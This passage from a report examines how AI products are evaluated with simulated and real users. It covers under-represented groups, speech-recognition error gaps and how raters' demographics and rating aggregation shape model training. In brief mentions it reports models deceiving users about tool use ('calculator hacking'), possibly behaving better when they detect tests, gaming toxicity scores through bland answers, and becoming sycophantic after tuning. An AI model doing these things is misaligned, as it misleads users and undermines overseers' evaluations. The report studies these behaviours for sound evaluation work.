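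One reason is that GPT-4o played every simulated patient, with the same instructions each time. It was told to stick to the case and describe it in short, plain sentences, which is most of what a good patient does. Each case ran ten times with each of the three models, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real people varied much more. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back information to test the model.

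*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks and found that the simulated customers also behaved too well. They were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and lacked realistic frustration or vagueness, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave the agents more positive feedback.

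Simulated users can also make a system look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries ask a shopping agent to change orders and return goods. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. Part of the second gap may be luck, because the researchers picked those tasks after only five simulated attempts, and an agent can fail five times at a task it sometimes completes.

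The simulated customers also matched some groups of real users less closely than others. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer could use simulated users to find obvious faults cheaply, but should not use them to estimate how often real users will succeed.

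### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google had learned some years earlier that an accurate system can fail because of the setting where it is used. Its tool screens for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model was more than 90 percent accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

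For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Many nurses had to take photographs in poor light, and the system rejected those that were too dark or blurred. It rejected more than a fifth of all photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections at several clinics also delayed uploads. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in two hours.

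According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team responded by having eye specialists review rejected photographs alongside the patient's records, so that a bad photograph no longer meant an automatic referral. This spared some patients a journey, a missed day of work and the worry of a possible false alarm.

An accuracy study would have missed the hours that people spent waiting or travelling. One such study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), tested the tool on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The tool performed excellently, catching 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked the same images.

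The tool has since screened 600,000 people at 45 sites in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of the photographs. Among patients with usable photographs, the tool caught 97 percent of the most serious cases. But 596 of the 4,537 patients, or 13 percent, had no usable photograph, so poor pictures were still a problem. Google now has partners in India and Thailand that aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years.

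### What blind testers and doctors each found

The 2023 Be My Eyes test of GPT-4 with vision allows a comparison between everyday users and experts, because OpenAI also had medically trained testers try the model. The medical testers found that it sometimes gave different readings of the same scan and could confuse the patient's left and right. Blind users and medical testers had reason to try different tasks, such as reading a menu or interpreting a scan, so neither group was likely to find the errors the other would find.

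The blind testers' complaints led OpenAI to work on describing faces. Users who doubted an answer from the AI could call a sighted volunteer through the app to check it. Be My Eyes opened the feature to all iPhone users in autumn 2023 and began releasing it on Android that December. A year later, errors that users could easily miss were still common in the diary study of a similar app.

### Scenarios from real conversations

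Scenarios cover only what their writers can imagine. A team that has only worked with good photographs is unlikely to write a scenario set in a dim room. People also find new uses for a product after its release. OpenAI, for instance, was late to recognise how many people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

Developers with existing users can build test scenarios from what those users typed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers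 used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecast with what happened.

When the rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult requests. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, which they may be able to fix.

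Real conversations are also hard for models to recognise as tests. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real use.

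People outside OpenAI can use the method too, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

But this method would not have found the failure in the Oxford study. It scores only the model's next reply, so it cannot show whether the person understood or followed the advice. It will also probably miss rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers left out business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and every conversation with an attached file. Old conversations also cannot test a new ability. When OpenAI first gave GPT-4 vision, its users' earlier chats were all text, so they could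 not show how the model would handle a blurred photograph of a menu.

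## Which groups are under-represented, and where do they drop out?

Replaying old conversations can only cover people who have already used the product. Developers have to collect feedback from everyone else another way, and people can drop out at five points. They may lack access to the product, the developer may not recruit them, they may be unable to take part in the language or format offered, they may choose not to respond, or data cleaning may remove their responses.

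### Access to the product

About 2 billion people do not use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82 percent of people in cities use the internet, but only 63 percent of people in rural areas do. Cost is one reason. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1 percent of average income, about three times the level ITU treats as affordable.

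Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The rate was 28.8 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows* gives 27.5 and 15.4 percent for the first quarter. The gap therefore grew by half a percentage point, though the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

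Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where less-resourced languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Less-resourced languages have little text or recorded speech for a model to learn from.

Within rich countries, the biggest differences are by age. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74. DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, found that 59 percent of adults had used it in the previous three months, but 8 percent of those aged 85 or over. Some of these non-users have chosen to stay offline. Among the 6 percent of UK adults without internet at home, most of whom are over 65, 68 percent said they were not interested or felt no need, according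 to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026).

Euronews (2026) reported that people with the most education used AI tools most in every EU country analysed except Ireland, where people with the least education used them most.

Children are missing from most of these statistics. Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 and Eurostat's youngest group starts at 16, so a ten-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with homework appears in neither.

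### Recruitment

Developers tend to recruit the people who will operate a system. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 people who had organised participation in AI projects around the world. Most had prioritised intended users, such as the doctors who would use a diagnostic tool. They found it harder to involve people the system would affect indirectly, such as the doctors' patients. One interviewee said, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development."

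The organisers also relied heavily on groups they already knew, which probably leaves out people who don't belong to any group. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects that other researchers considered successful, so ordinary projects may well reach even fewer affected people.

Some child welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide where to place a child. Developers can easily find the caseworkers, because the agencies employ them. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers also need to involve foster families and the young people themselves, and that leaving them out can lead to decisions that harm the young people. Involving children takes extra work because research with them usually requires a parent's consent. The Oxford study of medical advice recruited only adults.

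Disabled people often use AI themselves and are also affected by AI systems that others use. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed disabled and non-disabled people in the United States and found that 88 percent of them used voice-activated AI. Disabled respondents reported more experience than non-disabled respondents with AI being involved in denials of medical insurance. An insurer that tests its claims software only on its own staff will not get feedback from the people whose claims it denies.

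### Language and format

People who are invited to take part may still be unable to do the task. OpenAI's 2025 study of model behaviour, for instance, required participants to read English. It also asked them to compare four written answers at a time, which is hard for slow readers or people with little schooling.

The format can also exclude what people most want to tell the developer. Some organisers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed had asked participants to label data for a model that sorts things into fixed categories. The participants became frustrated when the conversation narrowed to those categories instead of covering their own problems. One organiser said that "sometimes the community just doesn't want to engage that way."

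Speaking instead of typing could help people who have trouble reading or using a keyboard, but only if the system understands them. Researchers measure a system's accuracy by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems were roughly twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers.

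Speech recognition has improved, but the gap between Black and White speakers remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States. All the speakers read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models, although for one model the difference from White speakers could have been chance. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.45 percent for Black speakers and 2.79 percent for White speakers. Reading aloud also leaves out the grammar and vocabulary of everyday dialect, so the gap could be larger in ordinary conversation.

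Comparing models only by the relative gap in error rates between groups can mislead developers. The least accurate of the nine models had the smallest relative gap, but only because it did badly for everyone. Its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6 percent, the highest of the nine.

A newer or larger model does not always help. The medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an error rate of 13.2 percent on Indian-accented English, while the large version's was 19 percent. About half of the large version's errors were words nobody had spoken. It transcribed a sentence about a man's unpopularity with rank-and-file officers as "the 1st day" repeated over and over.

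The failures are much worse for some people with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech and can result from a stroke, cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings. The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2 percent for mild dysarthria, as good as for typical speech, but every service had an error rate above 51 percent for severe dysarthria.

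Only eight people made those recordings, four of them with severe dysarthria, so the percentages are rough. The speakers also wore headset microphones, which record more clearly than a phone across the room. Instructing GPT-4o to transcribe the speech verbatim lowered its error rate for severe dysarthria from 60.1 to 52.9 percent, mainly because it stopped switching to other languages. Newer services may do better, but with error rates this high, even a large improvement could leave a voice assistant unusable.

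Speech recognition systems also tend to do worse for children and older adults than for middle-aged people, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field. Errors can harm people who aren't using the system. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), mistakes in automatic subtitles lowered viewers' opinions of the speaker, who may not know that the subtitles exist.

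### Choosing to respond

People have little reason to keep using a product that doesn't work for them. Alsayegh and Masood note that many people with dysarthria cannot change their speech to suit a voice system, so they have to give up on voice. They then no longer see the product's requests for feedback. Suppose 100 people with dysarthria try a voice assistant, and the 60 whose speech it cannot recognize leave within a week. A satisfaction survey the following month will reach only the other 40.

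Others never had much interest. An organiser told Cooper and Zafiroglu that recruiting was hard because "who cares enough to be part of it in the first place?" The interviews give reasons for declining but no response rates, so they cannot show which groups decline most often. People may also have sensible reasons to refuse, such as having no free time or having seen nothing change after answering earlier surveys.

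### Data cleaning

Removing poor-quality data can exclude some groups more than others. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) discarded recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the background noise. This helps keep errors caused by noise, such as a passing lorry, from being blamed on a speaker's accent. But people who live in crowded homes or own cheap phones probably produce a larger share of noisy recordings, and they need speech recognition to work in those conditions.

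Small groups can also disappear at the analysis stage. Ginjala and colleagues left groups with fewer than 50 recordings out of their fairness score because a score based on so few would be unreliable. Poor performance on an accent with 49 recordings therefore doesn't affect the result. In their follow-up study, OpenAI's researchers removed unclear entries from the criteria that participants had written. This can exclude input from people writing in a second language, whose entries are more likely to look unclear.

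A developer can easily check whether data cleaning excludes some groups more than others by comparing the share of responses removed from each. If cleaning removes 5 percent of all recordings but 30 percent of those from people over 75, the developer should review the rule used to remove them.

### Why a proportional panel misses failures

A panel recruited to match the population would still include very few people from small groups. Alsayegh and Masood cite an estimate that dysarthria affects 170 people in every 100,000. At that rate, a panel of 1,000 would include fewer than two people with dysarthria on average, and about 18 percent of such panels would include none.

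A larger group can be too small as well. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the population, and a product fails each of its members with a probability of 10 percent. A proportional panel of 1,000 includes 20 of them. The chance that a test with *n* people from the group shows no failure at all is:

P(no failures) = 0.9^n

| People from the group | Failures expected | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
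| 3 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% |

With 20 people, the developer would probably see a failure or two but would learn little about how common the problem is. Two failures among 20 people are consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 32 percent. Ten failures among 100 people narrow the range to about 5 to 18 percent.

The first row of the table may be closer to what developers get. If people in the group are 70 percent as likely as everyone else to get past each of the five points, they are about 17 percent as likely to reach the end (0.7^5). The group then makes up about 0.3 percent of the data instead of 2 percent.

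The overall failure rate also rises very little when a system fails a small group. If a failure affects 10 percent of a group that makes up 2 percent of users, it adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, to the overall rate. A developer who sees the rate rise from 1.0 to 1.2 percent may put it down to chance. Researchers therefore report results for each group separately. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) points out that earlier tests that did so found patterns the overall figures had hidden.

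Rare failures need far more testing. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, a developer needs enough trials without a single failure that such a run would happen at most 5 percent of the time if the rate were that high:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

A single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700. The developer also has to meet the requirement separately for each group it wants to make a claim about. If it recruited in proportion to population, it would have to run about 150,000 trials to get 3,000 from a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. Asking 100 people to do 30 trials each is easier than asking 3,000 people to do one each, but it provides less information, because a system that misunderstands someone once will probably misunderstand them again.

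### Ways to reach missing groups

A sample that matches the population will include few people from small groups, so there is good reason to deliberately recruit more of them. Google's *Collect user feedback* recommends this for accessibility testing, saying that most testers should be people with disabilities, older adults or others with specific needs, and only a few should have no disability. For a product aimed at people with visual impairments, it suggests a group in which 60 percent are fully or legally blind, 30 percent have low vision and 10 percent have no visual impairment.

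A panel that over-represents small groups is good for finding faults but cannot directly show how satisfied users are in general. The developer can correct for this by weighting the answers. If members of a 2 percent group make up 10 percent of a panel, each of them should count as one-fifth of a person in the overall average. Their answers keep their full weight when the developer looks at the group separately.

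Payment makes it easier for people with little money or free time to take part. It can cause problems for those whose disability benefits depend on their income, so the developer may have to let them choose how they are paid. Payment doesn't help to recruit people who never see the invitation.

Translation has to cover the whole exercise. To include someone who speaks only Lao, OpenAI would have had to translate the requests and answers into Lao, then translate her comments back without losing what she meant. Each added language raises the total cost, and the cost per person is highest for the languages with the fewest speakers.

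Partner organisations can reach people who would not respond to a technology company. One organiser told Cooper and Zafiroglu that it was crucial to have "a trusted partner, a convener." Partners can also improve the questions. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the survey in *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026). Mihalcea and colleagues want governments to consult community partners before that stage, when they decide what AI research to fund. An organisation's members may still differ from the people it speaks for, particularly those who are too ill or isolated to join.

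All of these methods make demands on the people they are meant to help. The estimate that Alsayegh and Masood cite implies that a city of 500,000 has about 850 people with dysarthria. If ten companies each wanted 100 of them, they would need 1,000, and the same few volunteers would probably do most of the work. Companies could reduce this burden by sharing results, or by testing on existing recordings if the speakers have agreed.

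People in the same group often differ, but a developer that recruits only one of them may treat that person as speaking for the whole group. Silverman and colleagues write "autistic people" because many autistic people strongly prefer it, and they make the same choice for blind and deaf people but not for every disability. Speech also varies, since cerebral palsy usually leaves speech fairly stable, while the speech of people with ALS, a progressive nerve disease, often gets worse. Feedback from one tester can reveal a fault but can't show how many other people it affects.

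Privacy is harder to protect in a small group. The recordings that Alsayegh and Masood used include only two speakers with mild dysarthria, a woman and a man, so any result for women with mild dysarthria is one person's result. A developer can protect such people by withholding figures for very small groups, but that hides the group again. Recruiting more people helps with both problems, but it asks more of the community. Otherwise, the developer can let outside auditors see the detailed results without publishing them.

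### Language models as stand-ins

Another proposal is to have a language model answer as if it belonged to the missing group. This costs little and requires no work from the community. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether requests were safe, and gave them a profile with each request, such as an Asian woman aged 18 to 25 with a college education. The requests came from an existing dataset, plus extra ones that another model wrote for subjects with few examples.

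GPT-4o did best, with a reliability score of 0.87, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent ratings. But a model's ratings can be consistent and still misrepresent what young Asian women think.

The researchers also see it as a strength that the ratings changed little with the profile. But they began from the view that demographic groups judge safety differently. If so, the ratings may leave out the differences that the simulated people were supposed to supply.

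The extra requests also had problems. When the researchers asked the model for a request reflecting the worldview of a female college student from an urban Asian background, it wrote about ethical debates over sustainable fashion, which looks more like a stereotype than a perspective. For privacy violations, they expanded a set of 15 requests to 150, but only 25 remained after they removed near-copies. They also drew the profiles for new requests in the same proportions as in the original data, so any group missing from the original would still be missing.

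Simulated people may be least accurate for the groups that developers most need to hear from. In the shopping-agent study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated customers matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than speakers of Standard American English. A developer could check a simulation against real answers from the group, but would have to recruit some of the people the simulation was meant to replace. With 100 real participants, the developer could test the simulation on some questions and then, with caution, use it for similar ones. Simulated people could also be used to find confusing questions before a survey goes out.

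Some failures will never appear in a simulation. A language model playing a man with severe dysarthria types clear sentences, so the developer would not find out that its speech recogniser gets half of a real speaker's words wrong.

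## Does it matter who rates a model's answers?

Recruiting raters from the groups that developers usually miss takes time and money. It changes a model only if those groups judge the same answers differently from everyone else and the model learns that difference in training. Several large studies have found differences between groups, though individuals within a group differ from each other much more than the groups do. There is less evidence about training, but it suggests that how a developer combines ratings can affect the model more than who gives them.

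### How groups judge the same answers

The usual reference point is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose themselves. For each opening message, they rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. No model suited most people, and even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others.

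Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that pick one model for everybody. When the panel contained only men, everyone else tended to get a model they liked less. Panels of 100 White Americans picked models that the US sample liked better on average than those picked by representative panels of the same size. A developer looking only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the White panels, even though their choices left non-White people worse off.

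Participants in PRISM wrote their own messages, so differences in their ratings can reflect what they asked as well as how they judge answers. If men ask more questions about aliens and a model answers those questions poorly, it will rank lower among men even if men and women have the same tastes. PRISM does contain some clusters of near-identical messages, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the answers, but the clusters are too small to measure the differences between groups.

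DIVE, a dataset from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem because its raters judged the same material. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built it for *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) from 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with the request that produced it. They recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Raters from 20 to 30 of those combinations scored each image for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

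A randomly chosen woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The figure was 57 percent for Black and White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and only 50.3 percent for the youngest and oldest raters. When people judged the harm to others, the figures fell to 52 percent for gender and 53 percent for Black and White raters, so some of the disagreement was about how an image affected the raters themselves.

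Small differences like these can still change a decision when only a few people make it, as is usual in safety testing. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then checking whether each average was high enough to flag the image as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men would have passed.

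A pool without Black raters, for example, would have missed at most about 6 percent of the bias images. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Those earlier raters were trained in safety policy, but they too passed many bias images that the diverse pool considered harmful. The researchers did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the training or the backgrounds explained the difference.

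### How much a rater's group explains

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) re-analysed eight safety datasets, including PRISM and DIVE. Age, gender and ethnicity helped to predict ratings in six of the eight. But some raters are consistently stricter than others, and demographics explained only about 5 percent of that variation on average. A rater's region of the world explained about as much. So nearly all the variation in strictness was between people a developer would have put in the same group.

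Combinations of traits can be more informative than single traits. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Women and the youngest raters each scored 1.04, but the youngest Black raters scored about 1.4.

Differences between groups also depend on the subject. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions, and their choices were consistent across every recorded demographic group. A developer might reasonably use any careful raters for questions like those and save the money for a diverse panel to rate hate speech.

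Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often the choice of raters changes a verdict. They sorted countries into four groups by how traditional or secular their values are and how much they prize self-expression over security. In most datasets, roughly 10 percent of items were rated unsafe by exactly one of the four groups. One was an online comment that called something disgusting and asked how long the Catholic Church would take "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular countries found it harmful, but all five from more traditional ones did.

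Chance probably accounts for part of the 10 percent figure. The researchers' rule counted an item if, for example, all three raters in one group called it unsafe and only one of three in another group did, and six people could easily split that way by chance. With a stricter rule, the figure fell to about 3 percent.

### Training models on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences affect a model's behavior. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five answers for toxicity, stereotypes, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, of which only 5,475 were about toxicity, spread over 1,761 answers.

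Men's odds of agreeing that an answer was toxic were 18 percent lower than women's, which means a smaller drop in the share who agreed. If 40 percent of women agreed, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Men's odds would be 0.55, so about 35 percent of men would agree. Ethnicity, politics, age and country made no clear difference to the toxicity ratings. But conservatives rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher than White participants did.

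The researchers then tuned seven small open models on women's ratings and, separately, on men's, using the same number of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better-rated answer more likely and the worse-rated one less likely. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1.

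Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.4 points lower on a 100-point scale than models tuned on men's. Tuning on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did tuning on White rather than Black participants' ratings. In all three comparisons, the model tuned on ratings from the harder-to-please group scored better.

So the difference between groups affected the models, but this effect was small compared with that of tuning itself. Tuning on everyone's ratings together lowered toxicity by 24.2 points.

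### Ways of combining ratings

Ali and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed how they handled disagreement among raters. Every answer had ratings from at least two people, and in about 85 percent of cases the raters did not all agree. The developer has to decide how to use these conflicting ratings to train the model.

Suppose five people rate the statement "This answer is toxic" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two choose 5 and three choose 2. The table shows what each method would pass on to the model and how much it reduced toxicity in the experiment.

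| Method | What the model is told | Fall in toxicity, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all ratings | Two ratings of 5 and three of 2 | 24.2 |
| Average and round | One rating of 3 (the average is 3.2) | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | One rating of 2 | 15.8 |
| Pick one rater at random | One rating, with a 40 percent chance of a 5 | 14.6 |
| Use only unanimous answers | Nothing, because the answer is dropped | 3.9 |

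With majority voting, the model learns that the answer is fine, just as it would if all five raters had chosen 2. If the ratings are averaged, it learns that the answer is borderline, but not that anyone strongly objected, since five ratings of 3 would give the same average. Keeping all the ratings is the only way to preserve the split. In the experiment, doing so lowered toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did (24.2 ÷ 15.8 = 1.53).

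A simpler case shows why the split survives training. Imagine a safety filter that learns to predict the probability *p* that a rater will call an answer unsafe. Training penalises the filter whenever it gave a low probability to what a rater actually said. With two "unsafe" ratings and three "safe" ones, the total penalty is:

penalty = −2 ln(*p*) − 3 ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = 2/5, so the filter learns that 40 percent of people would object. After a majority vote, the only rating left is "safe", the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), and the filter learns to push *p* towards zero. The developer then can't choose to block answers that 40 percent of people object to, because the filter gives them the same score as answers that nobody objects to. Averaging the ratings would not help if the developer rounded the result, since 0.4 rounds down to "safe".

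Developers can also train a model on how the raters split, which is called a soft label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes this for hate speech posts with three raters each, where a 2–1 vote becomes 0.67 and 0.33. It also tries a model with a separate output for each of 106 raters, trained to predict that person's ratings. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues more generally that when people systematically disagree, the spread of their ratings is a more accurate training target than any single rating.

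Soft labels don't always help much, however. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Training them on soft labels or individual raters' labels changed which comments the models and raters agreed on more than how closely they agreed overall. The models were only slightly better than a simple word-count method at predicting which comments people would disagree about.

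### How far to trust the experiment

Keeping all the ratings gives the model more to learn from than majority voting does, but this probably explains little of the 53 percent figure. Each answer had about three toxicity ratings, and majority voting reduces them to one, so keeping them all supplied roughly three times as many. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all.

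The poor result for unanimous answers may be due to a small training set. If raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers, only about 260 of the 1,761 were left to train on. The result therefore doesn't show that agreement is uninformative.

Majority voting had a different problem, which was frequent ties. Three people using a five-point scale often choose three different ratings, and two people who disagree always tie. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so majority voting often amounted to picking a rating at random, and the two methods had nearly the same result. A developer with five raters and a yes-or-no question would never have a tie, and might gain less from keeping every rating.

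A cleaner test would hold the amount of data constant. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows how to do this with pictures of everyday objects. Each round of training uses one person's vote on each picture, and the next round uses another person's, so the dataset never grows. This worked as well as soft labels when there were many votes per picture, and better when there were few. The same method would work for safety ratings, although people disagree more about what is toxic than about what is a truck.

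The comparison between women's and men's ratings has its own weaknesses. Raters within each group agreed only weakly, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means people agree no more than they would if someone had shuffled the ratings among the answers. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Two women rating the same answer disagreed 62 percent as much as chance would predict. Because women often disagree with each other, a model tuned on their ratings has not learned what women as a group think.

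Each participant also saw only five answers, drawn at random, so women and men rated partly different sets. Some of the 3.4-point gap could come from differences between those sets. The result's consistency across the seven models doesn't rule this out, because all seven learned from the same two sets. Tuning models on ratings from two random halves of the participants would show how large a gap arises by chance.

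The material was also unusual. All the prompts concerned gender, the topic on which one would most expect women and men to differ. The answers came from a single model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The seven tuned models had no safeguards either, so there was plenty of toxicity for tuning to remove. The effects would probably be smaller in a commercial chatbot that is already rarely abusive.

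GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores may be closer to some groups' judgments than to others'. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time, but the women and men whose ratings shaped the models did not score the resulting answers. A model can also lower its toxicity score by giving bland, useless answers, which would be a form of reward hacking.

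Later studies with other people and models also suggest that ratings change how a model behaves, but unevenly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to several versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a version tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings to the original model. A version tuned to each person's own ratings was only marginally better, so most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings of a varied group. Both tuned versions were also more sycophantic than the original.

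*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tuned four models to match the opinions of 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. The models moved closer to some groups' opinions than to others', even with the same amount of training. How much they flattered users also changed, by an amount that depended on the group. A developer that tunes a model to one group therefore has to check for unintended changes.

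### Whose judgment is right

Suppose most women call an answer toxic and most men do not. The women may have noticed an insult that the men missed, or they may have read one into a harmless sentence. We can't tell which from the ratings, because they are the same in both cases. The group that sees more harm can be wrong. For example, raters who don't know a dialect may mistake friendly slang for abuse.

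One answer in the study by Ali and colleagues praised women as "intelligent, caring, compassionate, and nurturing". A rater could see that as kind or as a stereotype, and many seem to have seen such answers as both. When raters found an answer emotionally aware, they also found it stereotyped a third of the time.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement among raters that call for different responses. Some raters misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's message when they should judge only the model's reply. Better training can fix that. Sometimes the rules are vague, as when a ban on offensive language leaves unclear whether a history lesson may quote a slur, and the developer needs to rewrite them. Other raters understand both the task and the rules but have different values.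 Training and clearer rules won't make them agree, so the developer has to choose between those values.

A gap between groups could come from any of these causes. If the German translation of a question were unclear, German and American raters might give different ratings without disagreeing. Asking raters for their reasons can help find the cause, and the DIVE raters left 5,372 comments that researchers can use for this. But people are not always good at explaining their own judgments, so Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's personal rules from the pattern of their ratings.

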